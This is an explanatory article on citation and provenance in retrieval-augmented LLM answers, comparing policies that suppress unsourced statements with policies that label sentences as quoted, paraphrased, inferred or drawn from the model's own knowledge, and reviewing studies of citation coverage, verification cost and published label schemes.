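# Labeling a language model's inferences instead of forbidding them

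## Statements no source makes, and two ways to handle them

Many people give a large language model a contract, a stack of reports or the results of a web search and have it write an answer with citations. Some sentences in the answer repeat what a document states. Others make statements found in none of the documents, because the model has combined two passages, made an evaluation or added something from its training. A developer can forbid those statements, or allow them on condition that every sentence in the answer carries a *provenance label*, which marks it as quoted, paraphrased, inferred or drawn from the model's own knowledge. Which policy serves readers better depends largely on whether models apply the labels correctly and whether readers look at them.

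### What a citation claims

Answering from documents is usually called retrieval-augmented generation. A search program picks passages that seem relevant to the question and adds them to the model's prompt, and the model then writes its answer. An answer's *sources* are the texts the model receives for it, whether from a search or from the user.

OpenAI's developer guide *citation formatting* advises developers to split source material into blocks, give each block a stable identifier such as "block1", and instruct the model to write that identifier, inside a fixed marker, after the text it supports. The application then turns the markers into links. The model generates the citation just as it generates the sentence before it. The guide's sample instructions forbid inventing identifiers, but nothing in the mechanism guarantees that block1 supports the sentence. *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone*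 (2026) warns that "retrieval is not automatically grounding" because the retrieved passages may be stale, incomplete or irrelevant.

The common standard for whether a source supports a sentence is Attributable to Identified Sources, which Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) set out in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. A sentence meets the standard if it is true with "According to the source" in front of it. *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin, 2024) applies this test to the sentence "Jupiter's largest moon, Ganymede, has a diameter of 5,268 km", which cites two web pages. One describes Jupiter's moon Ganymede as the largest in the solar system, and the other gives the diameter. Neither page alone supports the whole sentence, and the reader has to infer that the largest moon in the solar system is also Jupiter's largest.

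### Why useful answers go beyond their sources

Suppose a question asks which of two films had the director who died first. One passage may name the directors and others may give the dates of death, but no passage compares the dates, so the model has to. *RCER* (2026) tested how much this kind of linking helps by having a model analyse how the retrieved passages relate to one another before answering. With the passages and their order fixed, that step raised the F1 score (a measure of overlap with the correct answer) by 8.47 points on 2WikiQA, a set of questions that need several passages. At least 6.77 points of the gain came from the 983 of 1,000 questions for which the model already had every passage that annotators had marked as necessary, so the model had mostly been failing to connect passages it already had.

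A text may also include a statement no source makes because readers need background. *Who Are All The Stochastic Parrots Imitating?* (Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense, 2023) gives an example from text simplification, the rewriting of a passage for less expert readers. The source text mentions that penguins have adapted to environments as harsh as Antarctica. The simplified version adds that Antarctica is one of the coldest places on Earth all year round, which the source text does not state but a child reading about penguins may well need.

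*From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations* (Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig, 2026) describes a test using an invented quarterly report for a fictional company, Acme Corporation. The report included the sentence "Total revenue reached $847.2 million", and four commercial systems were asked for Acme's revenue in the second quarter of 2025. One returned only the figure, one returned the figure with the words around it, and one rounded it to "over $847 million". The fourth wrote that "revenue" was $847.2 million, which assumes that the user meant total revenue. A reader can check all four answers against a single line of the report.

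A model can't answer "Is Acme doing well?" by quoting a line from the report. The report may contain a growth percentage and phrases such as "strong performance", but the model has to decide which of these count as evidence, combine them into a verdict, and choose a standard for "well". Five percent growth might please a grocer but alarm a start-up's investors. Quoting more of the report does not help, because the standard has to come from outside it.

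### Suppression and labeling

*Suppression* is the policy of letting a model assert only what a source states or what the model can quote from one. Anthropic's developer guide for its Claude models, *Reduce hallucinations*, describes a strict form. In one sample prompt, the model drafts a press release, looks for a direct quotation to support each claim, and replaces every unsupported claim with empty brackets. The guide also suggests telling the model not to use its general knowledge at all. A less strict sample prompt has the model extract quotations from a privacy policy and then use them to analyse the policy, which leaves plenty of room for inference.

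*Labeling* lets a model assert more than its sources state, provided each sentence is labeled with its provenance. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4* has a similar rule: if a statement is an inference that no source directly supports, the model should "label it as an inference". A nearby rule limits claims to the supplied material, so together the two rules allow labeled inferences but not the model's own knowledge. This advice is for one model and has not lasted as a general rule. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* recommends "clearly labeled assumptions" for drafts with little citable support. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, written for a newer model, has no rule about inferences, and its only related instruction is that the model should state its assumptions.

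Many systems follow neither policy. *Reasoning-Search-Augmented LLMs* (2026) ranks systems by how closely they tie answers to the evidence. In the loosest systems, the passages only inform the model, which may ignore them or add details they do not support. The reader then can't tell which statements are quoted, inferred or invented.

### Five sentences about one trial

A small invented case makes the differences easier to see. A model receives two sources.

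> Source A: "Dr. Okafor approved every trial at the Harwick site."
>
> Source B: "The March trial was held at Harwick."

Here are five sentences it might write, with what each policy would do to them.

| Sentence | Relation to the sources | Suppression | Labeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dr. Okafor approved every trial at the Harwick site." | Quotation | Prints it | Prints it as *quoted from A* |
| Every trial at the Harwick site had Dr. Okafor's approval. | Paraphrase | Prints it, or the quotation in its place if the system is strict | Prints it as *paraphrased from A* |
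| Dr. Okafor approved the March trial. | Deduction | Omits it | Prints it as *inferred from A and B* |
| Dr. Okafor knew the risks of the March trial. | Inference that needs an assumption | Omits it | Prints it as *inferred from A and B*, ideally with the assumption |
| A clinical trial normally needs an ethics committee's approval before it starts. | Own knowledge | Omits it | Prints it as *own knowledge* |

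The deduction works because Source A covers every trial at the site and Source B places the March trial there. The sentence about risks also needs a rule such as "whoever approves a trial knows its risks". A rule like this, which licenses the step from evidence to conclusion and often goes unstated, is called a *warrant*. This one is plausible but may be false, since Dr. Okafor may have signed the forms without reading them. The table labels both sentences "inferred". Sarkar and colleagues would like separate labels for deductions and for inferences that rest on assumptions.

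The concept that separates the two is *entailment*. A text entails a sentence if the sentence must be true whenever the text is. To test for it, try to describe a situation in which everything in the text is true and the sentence is false. For the sentence about risks this is easy. For "Dr. Okafor approved the March trial" it is impossible, as long as "Harwick" and "the Harwick site" are the same place. (That is an assumption too. Sarkar and colleagues warn that one can find a tacit premise in almost any inference, so a labeling scheme that counted every one of them would never finish.)

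Two sources can together entail a claim that neither entails alone. Source A connects Dr. Okafor to the March trial and Source B gives the trial's location, so a claim that connects Dr. Okafor to that location needs both. *InteGround* (2025) gives a longer example, the claim that Leo appears in different parts of the sky over the year because the Earth orbits the sun. Proving it takes three premises: Leo is a constellation, constellations contain stars, and the orbit makes stars appear in different places at different times of year.

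Entailment also distinguishes a paraphrase from a deduction. If *Q* is the set of quotations behind a sentence *u*, then in the notation of Worledge and colleagues a paraphrase satisfies *Q* ⇔ *u*, while a deduction satisfies only *Q* ⇒ *u*. A reader could recover all of Source A from the paraphrase in the table, but could not work out what happened to the April trial from "Dr. Okafor approved the March trial".

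Entailment in real language is less exact than the arrows suggest. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, call the logic of such judgments "approximate reasoning". They have to assume that a source does not contradict itself, since by strict logic a contradiction entails every sentence. Entailment can also depend on background knowledge. "The cat sat on the mat" entails that an animal sat on the mat only if the reader may use the fact that cats are animals. *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning over a passage, counts an answer as grounded if it follows from the passage alone, and as not grounded if it introduces new information. By that rule the deduction about Dr. Okafor is grounded and the sentence about risks is not. A developer could therefore use a milder form of suppression that allows entailed sentences,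 and it would print the third sentence in the table.

Even a valid deduction may be false if Source A is wrong. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) distinguishes claims that the passages support, claims they refute, and claims they leave ungrounded, because an ungrounded claim may still be true.

### The main argument for each policy

The argument for suppression is that it makes checking easier. A program can compare a quotation with its source character by character. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), which traces errors in automated research systems, checks word-for-word excerpts this way, but puts other sentences through an entailment test, which is a judgment and can go wrong. Human readers save effort too. Worledge and colleagues point out in their 2024 paper that someone reading a quotation only needs to make sure that it has not lost its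 context, while someone reading a rewritten sentence must also decide whether the rewriting is faithful. The argument is strongest for the strict version of suppression, because once paraphrase is allowed, somebody has to judge the paraphrases.

A system that suppresses inferences has two ways to respond when a user asks, "Did Dr. Okafor approve the March trial?" It can print Source A and Source B side by side and let the user combine them, which works well enough for two short sentences but less well when they are three hundred pages apart among forty other quotations. Or it can reply that no source states who approved the March trial. That reply is accurate, but most people who read it will conclude that the question is open, when the sources together answer it. In the Acme case, the system can only repeat verdicts that a source has already given, so a user who asks whether the company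 is doing well may get "strong performance", which is the company's opinion of itself.

Labeling gives the user the sentence that answers the question and shows what it is based on. Sarkar and colleagues note that readers rarely have the time or expertise to audit every claim, and that a bare "supported" doesn't help them choose which ones to check. Two supported answers may need very different amounts of scrutiny, and a label can show the reader which one needs more. However, the model usually writes the label too, and a sentence it made up does more harm with "inferred from A and B" attached than without it. Shaier and colleagues describe the same problem with citations, which raise users' trust in a sentence even though few users will check each one.

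### Corroborating and contributing sources

Sources A and B can support a sentence without having caused the model to write it. In 2023, Worledge, Shen and colleagues distinguished a *corroborating source*, which supports a statement whether or not the model used it, from a *contributing source*, which caused the model to write the statement.

Corroboration is a relation between two texts, so the same sources would corroborate a sentence whichever model produced it. Contribution depends on the particular model: a source contributed if the output would change without it. Worledge, Shen and colleagues define this for training documents, comparing the model with one trained without the document. They also ask what should count as a change. Suppose the model gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometers. On one of their measures, a document contributed if the model would have written "at least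 3,000 kilometers" without it, but not if it would have written "3,475,000 meters", which is the same claim.

*ContextCite* (2024) applies the idea to passages in the prompt. This experiment takes far less compute, because it only requires deleting a passage and running the same model again. Removing part of the input to see whether the output changes is called *ablation*.

A source can contribute to a statement without corroborating it, or corroborate it without contributing to it. Suppose the model misreads Source A and writes "Dr. Okafor ran the March trial". No source corroborates this, but Source A contributed to it. *ContextCite* uses misreadings of this kind to argue for tracing causes, because the trace leads to the passage that the model misread. For the opposite case, suppose the prompt also includes a Source C, which reads "Clinical trials need an ethics committee's approval."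 The model then writes the last sentence of the table, which it would have written without Source C. Source C corroborates the sentence, but deleting Source C doesn't change the output. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) warns that what a model learned in training can mask the influence of a passage, so an unchanged output does not prove that the passage played no part.

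A citation indicates only that a source supports the answer. *Citation Failure* (2025) states this kind of corroboration as its goal, and Shaier and colleagues accept a citation that supports the answer even if the cited text was not the reason for it. Provenance labels vary in what they indicate. Anyone who has the source can verify "quoted" or "paraphrased" by comparing the two texts. "Own knowledge" is a claim about what caused the model to write a statement, so a reader who finds the sentence about ethics committees in Source C still cannot tell whether the label is false. "Inferred from A and B" is a claim about both the texts and the cause. A reader can work out whether A and B entail that Dr. Okafor approved the March trial, but cannot tell from the page whether the model reached the conclusion that way.

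## What answers gain and lose between quotation and inference

An answer made only of quotations is easy to check, but it may be long, awkward or missing the conclusion the reader asked for. Worledge and colleagues (2024) tried to measure what changes as a system quotes less and infers more. They had one model write several versions of each answer from the same quotations, then paid people to rate the versions and check the citations. The systems date from 2024, so the scores for the one commercial product tested are two years old. The comparison between versions should stay useful longer, though a better model might narrow some of the gaps.

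### Five kinds of answer

The scheme sorts answers by the relation between each sentence *u* and its quotations *Q*.

| Kind | Condition on each sentence | What the model may do |
|---|---|---|
| Extractive | *u* is a single quotation | Select passages |
| Quoted | *Q* ⇔ *u*, and *u* contains every quotation in *Q*, in quotation marks | Join quotations with a few words of its own |
| Paraphrased | *Q* ⇔ *u* | Reword, without adding or dropping information |
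| Entailed | *Q* ⇒ *u* | Reword, drop information and draw conclusions that the quotations entail |
| Abstractive | *Q* ⇒ the claims in *u* that have a citation | All of the above, and add claims with no citation |

A page of search results is extractive. A chatbot's answer with no citations is abstractive, because the condition applies to cited claims and the answer has none.

Each condition below "quoted" is looser than the one above it, so a quoted sentence also meets the condition for an entailed one. The kinds are therefore poor substitutes for provenance labels. "Entailed" includes sentences that only leave something out. If a source gives Ganymede's diameter and adds that the moon is larger than Mercury, a sentence that repeats only the diameter is entailed, though it involves no inference. Inferences that need a warrant, such as the one about Dr. Okafor and the risks, are classed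 as abstractive, along with whatever the model recalls about ethics committees. The results for entailed answers therefore concern trimming and strict deduction, and they provide little evidence about judgments such as whether Acme is doing well.

### How the experiment worked

The researchers gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, a question with source snippets of about 1,000 characters each and told it to answer in word-for-word quotations. They did this ten times per question and kept the version with the fewest words outside quotation marks. On average, 82% of the words in these answers were quoted. GPT-4 then revised the quoted answer three times, rewording it for the paraphrased answer, making it more concise for the entailed answer and adding information for the abstractive answer. The researchers used another prompt to match each new sentence to the quotations that supported it.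 The extractive answer was the list of snippets the quotations came from.

Two other systems wrote the answer first and then looked for citations. In one, GPT-4 answered from memory, and Google's Vertex service then searched a set of web passages for support for each sentence. The other was Google's Gemini app with its "Double-check response" feature, which the researchers used in August and September 2024.

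The 480 questions came from four sets: real Google searches, similar searches with a request to explain the answer to a third-grader, questions that need facts from several passages, and consumers' medical questions. Thirty-one crowd workers who had passed a screening test rated the answers from 1 to 3 for fluency and for *perceived utility*, meaning how well an answer seemed to address the question, how concise it was and whether its style suited the request. They then checked the citations, counting one as *precise* if its source supported at least one claim in the sentence. *Citation coverage* was the share of sentences whose cited sources together supported every claim. The researchers timed how long each worker took to decide whether a sentence was covered, and divided that time by the worker's average for quoted sentences so that slow readers would not distort the comparison.

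### Usefulness and support

Perceived utility was over 200% higher for answers that GPT-4 wrote from memory than for extractive answers. A score between 1 and 3 can't rise by more than 200%, so the percentage was presumably calculated from a rescaled score. It is safer to read it as a rise from near the bottom of the scale to near the top. Citation precision stayed between 95% and 100% for all the answers built from quotations.

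Coverage fell to 43.4% for GPT-4 with Vertex and 15.0% for Gemini. The drop is much smaller among the answers built from quotations, as the paper's counts of failed sentences show. The table below turns those counts into shares of all sentences. (The 43.4% and 15.0% leave out sentences that need no citation, so they differ slightly from the table.)

| System | Fully supported | Cited, but not fully supported | No citation | Words per answer |
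|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted | 90% | 3% | 7% | 57 |
| Paraphrased | 89% | 8% | 3% | 60 |
| Entailed | 85% | 12% | 3% | 33 |
| Abstractive | 76% | 14% | 10% | 38 |
| GPT-4 + Vertex | 43% | 18% | 38% | 34 |
| Gemini | 17% | 13% | 70% | 48 |

Coverage fell by five points between quotation and entailment, and by more than thirty between the abstractive answers and those of GPT-4 with Vertex, which are also abstractive. So most of the drop came from adding citations after the answer was written. Citations are hard to find at that stage, partly because a sentence may need two sources that each support half of it, and a search that tests sources one at a time will reject both. Gemini never showed more than one citation per sentence.

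The middle column matters more to a reader than the total. Readers can see when a sentence has no citation, but they have to open the source to find that a citation supports only part of a sentence. Partly supported sentences rose from 3% of quoted sentences to 12% of entailed ones. Rewording often caused the problem by making a claim more specific than its source.

### Two films and their directors

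One question in the study is whether the directors of *La Vuelta de Martín Fierro* and *Joy Division* come from the same country. According to the sources, Enrique Dawi, an Argentine, directed the first film, which is also Argentine, and Reg Traviss, who is British, directed the second. The quoted answer repeats the source statements one after another, and the paraphrased answer rewords them. Neither states whether the countries match, because no source compares the two men. Only the entailed answer, which begins with "No", states that the countries differ.

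The example also shows that the answers fit their definitions only loosely. The paraphrase says Dawi is recognized for his contributions to Argentine cinema, but the quotation only calls him an Argentine director and screenwriter. Each kind of answer is named for the instruction GPT-4 received. The workers checked whether the sources supported each sentence, which is the ⇒ half of the condition, but nobody checked the other half. The entailed answer cites three of the four quotations and omits the one that gives Dawi's nationality. The quotation it cites for him calls the film Argentine, which doesn't establish its director's nationality.

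Worledge and colleagues examined quoted answers that had received less than the top rating for utility. Among questions that need several passages, 52.5% of these answers listed the premises but left out the conclusion. In the other three question sets, the share was 10% or less, and the usual complaint was length or style. For example, the quoted answer to a question about how often a diabetic should check their blood sugar combined nine quotations, including instructions for pricking a finger. A third-grader who asked about the Episcopal Church got an answer containing the words "bicameral" and "synodical". For most of these questions, a system could have done better by rewording and cutting, without inferring anything.

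Of the quoted answers that fell short of the top rating, 65.4% had a paraphrased version that reached it and 89.6% had an entailed version that did. These figures are slightly too favorable to the rewritten versions, because ratings are noisy and an answer picked for its low score will tend to do better on a second rating even if it is unchanged.

### Quotations that mislead, and conclusions that don't follow

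Quoting a source exactly does not guarantee a faithful answer. One quoted answer stated that the right to property in India is a legal right but not a fundamental one, which the source gave only as an option in a multiple-choice question. Another answer, about a former member of the group Destiny's Child, joined her replies from an interview without naming her, so the system appeared to be saying "I never left Destiny's Child". Such cases were rare. The researchers confirmed three out-of-context citations among 1,383 that they sampled from the quoted answers.

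Inference produced its own errors. Asked whether Vavan and Kukuyevka are in the same country, the entailed system replied "Yes" and then explained that they are not. Gemini gave two directors' birth years as 1956 and 1937, then said the one born in 1956 was older. Both answers contain the facts needed for the right conclusion, so a reader who only checked those facts against their sources would miss the mistake.

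A source can corroborate a claim without having contributed to it, as in an answer about the television comedy *30 Rock*. The question was who played Jack's mother, and the quoted answer reproduced a sentence that refers to the actress only as "she". The abstractive answer correctly named her as Elaine Stritch. GPT-4 was given only the quoted answer when it wrote this, so the name must have come from its training. The cited web page is Stritch's biography, so a worker would pass the sentence as covered, but "paraphrased" would still be the wrong label for her name.

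### What checking costs

Paraphrasing quoted answers increased the time workers needed to verify a sentence by over 40%. They needed up to three times as long for sentences from GPT-4 with Vertex as for quoted ones. Faulty sentences take longer to judge, but the trend also appears when only fully supported sentences are counted. The number of citations explains some of it. Cited sentences from GPT-4 with Vertex had 3.14 citations on average, against 1.19 for quoted ones. Yet Gemini's sentences, with one citation each, took longer than any of those built from quotations.

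An entailed answer has far fewer words than a quoted one, so checking time can also be compared per answer. When the researchers timed whole answers in which every sentence had a citation, the entailed and abstractive ones took about as long to check as the quoted ones, or longer. Their brevity offset some of the extra effort per sentence. Paraphrased answers did badly on this measure because they were as long as quoted answers but lacked quotation marks.

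The workers also made mistakes. The researchers rechecked 16 citations that workers had marked as imprecise in quoted answers and agreed with only three of the verdicts.

### Newer measurements

Two papers from 2026 address parts of the same question, though neither repeats the human study. In *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Mody (2026) had a small open model answer questions from shortened versions of the retrieved passages, and scored its citations with an entailment model, a program that estimates whether one text entails another. When the shortened version was a newly written summary, citation precision was 0.86 against the summary and 0.12 against the original passages. In one case the model answered that Virginia has 34 state parks and cited a document giving that number, but the document was the summary itself, which had no link to a source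 page.

The 0.12 is probably too low a score for inference. The tracing procedure counts a summary as supported only if a single snippet entails it, so a correct statement combined from two snippets fails. A second scoring model found nearly the same gap on 100 of the questions (0.78 against 0.13), but no human checked either model's scores. The risk still applies to any system that writes in stages, because a label such as "paraphrased" may be accurate for the model's notes but not for the source. Worledge and colleagues avoided this by tying every rewritten sentence to the original quotations.

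Mody also measured whether answers contained the expected phrases, which is closer to correctness than perceived utility. The score was 0.34 with the full passages and fell to 0.15 when a program kept only the most relevant original sentences, about 6% of the text. This drop came from leaving out evidence, which would affect a quoting system as much as any other.

Quotation can work very well when the answer sits in a few lines of a document. *SafeLLM* (Ive, Jozsa and colleagues, 2026) tested systems that answer clinical questions from British hospital and national guidelines. In the best version, the model returns only line numbers and a program prints those lines, which kept up to 95% of the relevant terms in the reference answers. A version that asked for the smallest safe set of sentences systematically left things out. One of the three question sets had reference answers made of guideline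 lines, so its questions were bound to have quotable answers.

### Suppression and labeling after these results

The 2024 study supports the main argument for strict suppression. Quoted sentences were the fastest to check and the best supported, and their failures were mostly visible. But strict suppression is less useful to readers who need a conclusion that no passage states, or who need the material in other words. Worledge and colleagues therefore recommend quotation for tasks like helping lawyers find documents, and paraphrase or entailment, checked by an expert, for tasks like simplifying medical records. A milder suppression that allows entailed sentences would recover most of the lost usefulness, but it would also allow four times as many sentences whose citations look adequate and are not.

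The usefulness ratings deserve less weight, however, because workers rated the answers with the citations removed and often did not know enough to tell whether an answer was true. The system that wrote from memory could therefore earn a high score for a fluent mistake. The top rating also required an answer to be concise, which put quoted answers at a disadvantage.

The study offers one piece of indirect evidence about labeling. Quotation marks are a provenance label, and the written guidelines told workers they could trust every quotation to match its source word for word. This was true because a program had matched the strings. Some of the time saved on quoted sentences must come from that assurance. No program can verify a label such as "inferred from 1 and 4" as reliably.

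The guidelines and sample screens show citation numbers, highlighted source passages and quotation marks, but nothing that distinguishes a paraphrase from an inference. Nobody saw the same sentence both with and without a label. A label reading "inferred from 1, 2, 3 and 4" on the film answer might have led a reader to compare the nationalities, or it might have convinced the reader that somebody had already done so. The workers were paid to check every sentence, whereas *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) found that users of chat systems hovered over or clicked on references less than 25% of the time.

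Worledge and colleagues acknowledge that their 2024 study did not test whether citations help people catch false statements. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) describes an experiment that could test this. About 30% of the AI's answers are wrong, and the researchers record how long readers take and whether they judge the answers correctly. The experiment compares original documents, retrieved passages and model-written explanations. Adding a group that sees provenance labels, some of them false, would test whether labels help readers catch false statements.

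## Which labels to use and what they attach to

A developer who adopts labeling has to choose a set of labels and decide whether each one attaches to a sentence, a single claim or a link to a source. Researchers and companies have published several sets, which define "quotation" differently. Most have no label for the model's own knowledge.

### Label sets in research and in products

Sarkar and colleagues give five examples of labels a full set might contain: direct quotation, paraphrase, deduction, induction, and support that depends on assumptions. Induction reasons from cases to a general claim, for example that Dr. Okafor approves every trial because the last twelve were approved. Their paper is a proposal and includes no tests on annotators or readers.

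*TROVE* (Zhu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset that links each sentence of existing summaries and answers to source sentences. It labels each link as *quotation*, *compression* (which includes summaries), *inference* or *others* (for rare cases such as a sentence that contradicts its source). *GenProve* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write labels of this kind along with its answers, but drops *others* as too rare and too vague to train on.

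Gemini's "Double-check response" feature, which Worledge and colleagues used in their 2024 study, highlights statements in color. According to Google's help page *View related sources & double-check responses from Gemini Apps*, which still described the feature in March 2026, green means that Google Search found content likely similar to the statement. Orange means that it found content likely different from the statement, or found nothing relevant. A statement has no highlight if Google has too little information to evaluate it or if it isn't meant to convey a fact. Microsoft's *Google Gemini*, a page of design examples, describes the colors as a visual expression of uncertainty.

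Two schemes label statements that come from the model's own knowledge. *Ai2 Scholar QA* (Singh, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a free tool from the Allen Institute for AI that writes reports on scientific literature. Its instructions tell the model to cite a source for each claim and to cite "LLM Memory" for anything it writes from its own knowledge. *CiteEval* (2025), a method for grading citations, reserves the citation number 0 for such statements.

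| Set | Labels | What a label attaches to | Own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarkar and colleagues, proposal | Direct quotation, paraphrase, deduction, induction, support that depends on assumptions | A statement and the document or documents behind it | No label |
| Zhu and colleagues, TROVE | Quotation, compression, inference, others | Each link between an answer sentence and a source sentence | No label |
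| Wei and colleagues, GenProve | Quotation, compression, inference | Each link between an answer sentence and a source sentence | No label |
| Google, Gemini double-check | Green, orange, no highlight | A statement in the answer | Not distinguished |
| Singh and colleagues, Ai2 Scholar QA | Source citation, "LLM Memory" | A claim | "LLM Memory" |
| *CiteEval* | Source numbers, 0 | A statement, usually a sentence | 0 |

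### Where the sets conflict

The five sentences about Dr. Okafor show the differences between the first three sets.

| Sentence | Sarkar and colleagues | TROVE | GenProve |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dr. Okafor approved every trial at the Harwick site." | Direct quotation | Quotation | Quotation |
| Every trial at the Harwick site had Dr. Okafor's approval. | Paraphrase | Compression or quotation | Quotation or compression |
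| Dr. Okafor approved the March trial. | Deduction | Inference | Inference |
| Dr. Okafor knew the risks of the March trial. | Depends on assumptions | Inference | Inference |
| A clinical trial normally needs an ethics committee's approval before it starts. | No label | No label | No label |

The paraphrase has two possible labels in both research sets because neither paper classifies paraphrase consistently. Zhu and colleagues count it as compression in the body of their paper, but their annotator manual lists it under quotation. Wei and colleagues define a quotation as a sentence that "copies or closely paraphrases" its source, but tell the experts who check the labels to allow only minor grammatical changes.

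Even the stricter instructions let the wording change. One sample in the GenProve paper combines two source sentences into one that gives the dates when the television series *Bunk'd* was renewed for a third season and when that season premiered. The sample labels the links to both sources as quotation, though a search of the sources for the combined sentence would find nothing. Readers therefore can't rely on "quotation" in these datasets to mean the source's exact wording, and a set of labels meant for readers should reserve "quoted" for exact matches.

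The "inference" label is also broad. TROVE's annotation manual includes *expansion* under inference, meaning that a sentence adds new details to what the source states. The simplified penguin passage would qualify because it added that Antarctica is one of the coldest places on Earth, although that fact came from the writer's background knowledge. GenProve accepts "reasonable commonsense inference", which would probably include the sentence about Dr. Okafor and the risks. In either scheme, a reader who sees "inference" can't tell whether the conclusion must be true if the sources are, or only seems likely.

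Gemini's colors would give different results again, because they depend on what is on the web. If Sources A and B are private documents, Google Search can't find them, so an exact quotation from Source A could appear in orange. The sentence about ethics committees would probably appear in green. Google warns that the linked page is not necessarily one Gemini used to write the answer, so green is evidence only that the page supports the sentence. Orange covers both statements that the web contradicts and statements that it doesn't mention, which call for different responses.

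### Text the model writes from memory

Singh and colleagues introduced the "LLM Memory" label after first restricting their system to summarizing quotations from the papers it retrieved. When the papers were not relevant enough, the system discussed the quotations and never answered the question. Also, for more than 30% of the computer science questions in their benchmark, the experts' grading criteria required background information that the question might not have asked for. Singh and colleagues changed the instructions so that the model could fill such gaps from memory and label what it added.

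The institute later built the tool into Asta, its research assistant. Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa (2026), in *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System*, submitted the same ten questions to Asta twice, four days apart. They saw the memory label mainly in the first round and almost never in the second, though they give no counts. The references also changed between rounds. For one question, only 13 of the 38 papers cited in the first report appeared in the second. We can't tell from the reports alone whether the search found better passages the second time and left fewer gaps to fill, or the model labeled less of what it wrote from memory.

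Most of the systems in the table leave the model's own knowledge unmarked, but readers may not be able to identify it by a missing citation. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tested four open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They attached citations to 89% to 100% of the claims they answered from memory, about as often as for claims taken from the passages. A reader who trusted only cited sentences would have accepted nearly all the claims from memory, though larger models might cite more carefully.

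### Sentence, claim or block

Labels naturally attach to whole sentences, but one sentence can combine information from a source with the model's own knowledge. *CiteEval* gives the example of a sentence that cites source 1 and says that a network hub repeats whatever it hears, while a switch is smarter and can direct traffic. The retrieved source supports the claim about hubs, but the claim about switches comes from the model. *CiteEval* holds that such a sentence can never earn the top citation rating, because even the best possible citation would not let a reader verify all of it. Adding a 0 next to the 1 would show that part of the sentence is the model's own knowledge, but not which part.

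Labeling each claim separately solves that problem. *PaperTrail* (2026), an interface for questions about scholarly papers, breaks text into "atomic" claims and compares this with a version that attributes whole sentences to papers. Splitting a sentence can remove context, though. In *CiteEval*'s own split, the second claim reads "A switch is a more intelligent device that can identify and direct traffic", and the reader no longer learns what the switch is more intelligent than. Sarkar and colleagues warn about this kind of loss, noting that whoever splits a sentence has to decide how finely to cut it and how much context to keep with each piece. Smaller units also put more labels on the page.

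Some developers label whole blocks instead. The rules for machine-written reports in *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026) allow interpretation only in block quotations that begin "AI-Interpretation:". Everything outside those blocks has to describe the evidence and cite a figure, a table or the dataset's statistics. Readers can easily see which text is interpretation. But the rule separates conclusions from the facts they rest on, and the label doesn't distinguish safe deductions from guesses.

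A developer can also instruct the model to give each sentence a single origin, so that one label fits the whole sentence. The sentence about hubs and switches would become two, one with a citation and one labeled as the model's own knowledge. The prose would be choppier, but readers could see which part to check without a separate list of claims. This seems the best compromise for most answers.

### Several sources, and conclusions drawn from conclusions

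TROVE and GenProve label each link to a source separately, so one sentence can have several labels. In GenProve's sample prompt, a sentence about an Irish hurling final is labeled as a quotation from one document and a compression of another. The reference answers in the GenProve dataset average about four labeled sentences and nearly eight labeled links. That much detail suits a program that grades answers, but it would clutter an answer meant for people to read.

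Separate links also lose information when a conclusion depends on several sources together. If Source A and Source B jointly entail that Dr. Okafor approved the March trial, but neither does so alone, the sentence in the GenProve format would have two links, each labeled "inference". It would look the same if each source implied the conclusion independently. But if Source A turned out to be wrong, the conclusion would keep some support only if the sources were independent. Sarkar and colleagues leave open whether a label should relate a statement to one excerpt, a set of excerpts, or a structure that records how the excerpts fit together. A label for an inference has to cover at least the set of excerpts that jointly support it.

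Another question is how to show conflicting evidence. Suppose another document states that Dr. Lindqvist approved the March trial. The conflict could have its own label, appear as a warning on the group of sources, or be stated in the sentence itself. The last option is the easiest to read: "Sources A and B together imply that Dr. Okafor approved the trial, but Source D names Dr. Lindqvist."

Conclusions can also rest on other conclusions. From the two original sources, a model might infer that Dr. Okafor approved the March trial, then that Dr. Okafor knew its risks, then that Dr. Okafor judged those risks acceptable. If each label lists only the original documents, all three sentences are labeled "inferred from A and B", although each is less certain than the one before. GenProve's labels have this limit because they can point only to source sentences. *CiteEval* also considers whether the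 user's message or the rest of the response supports a claim, so it can recognize a sentence that depends on an earlier one. A provenance label could do the same, as in "inferred from sentence 1, assuming that whoever approves a trial knows its risks".

An inference may rest partly on the model's own knowledge. If the model writes that the March trial had an ethics committee's approval, it is combining Source B with a general rule that neither source states. The label should read "inferred from B and own knowledge", because "inferred from B" leaves out the premise most likely to be wrong.

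### How few labels will do

Sarkar and colleagues propose starting with a long list of possible relations and merging them by two criteria. *Discriminability* is whether trained annotators can reliably tell two categories apart. *Actionability* is whether the difference matters for what people do with the labels, for example in an interface that shows readers where statements come from.

*Kosmos* (2025), which describes an AI system for scientific research, gives an example of an actionable distinction because its evaluators tested three kinds of claim differently. They tried to reproduce data-analysis claims with their own analysis, looked for support for literature claims in published work, and judged whether interpretations were reasonable inferences from the report, without analyzing any data.

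*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) lists nine things that a trustworthy literature review should distinguish, including statistical analyses, findings that only one laboratory supports, conflicting evidence, and conclusions that the reviewing system generated itself. Only the last of these is a provenance label. The others describe the state of the published evidence. They are useful, but they belong in the text of the answer, since a single sentence might need several of them.

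The four labels *quoted*, *paraphrased*, *inferred* and *own knowledge* are actionable because each calls for a different check. For an inference, the reader has to check the reasoning as well as the passages, and for a claim from the model's own knowledge, the reader has to look for evidence elsewhere. Paraphrases took more effort to verify than quotations in the 2024 study, and merging those two labels would hide the difference.

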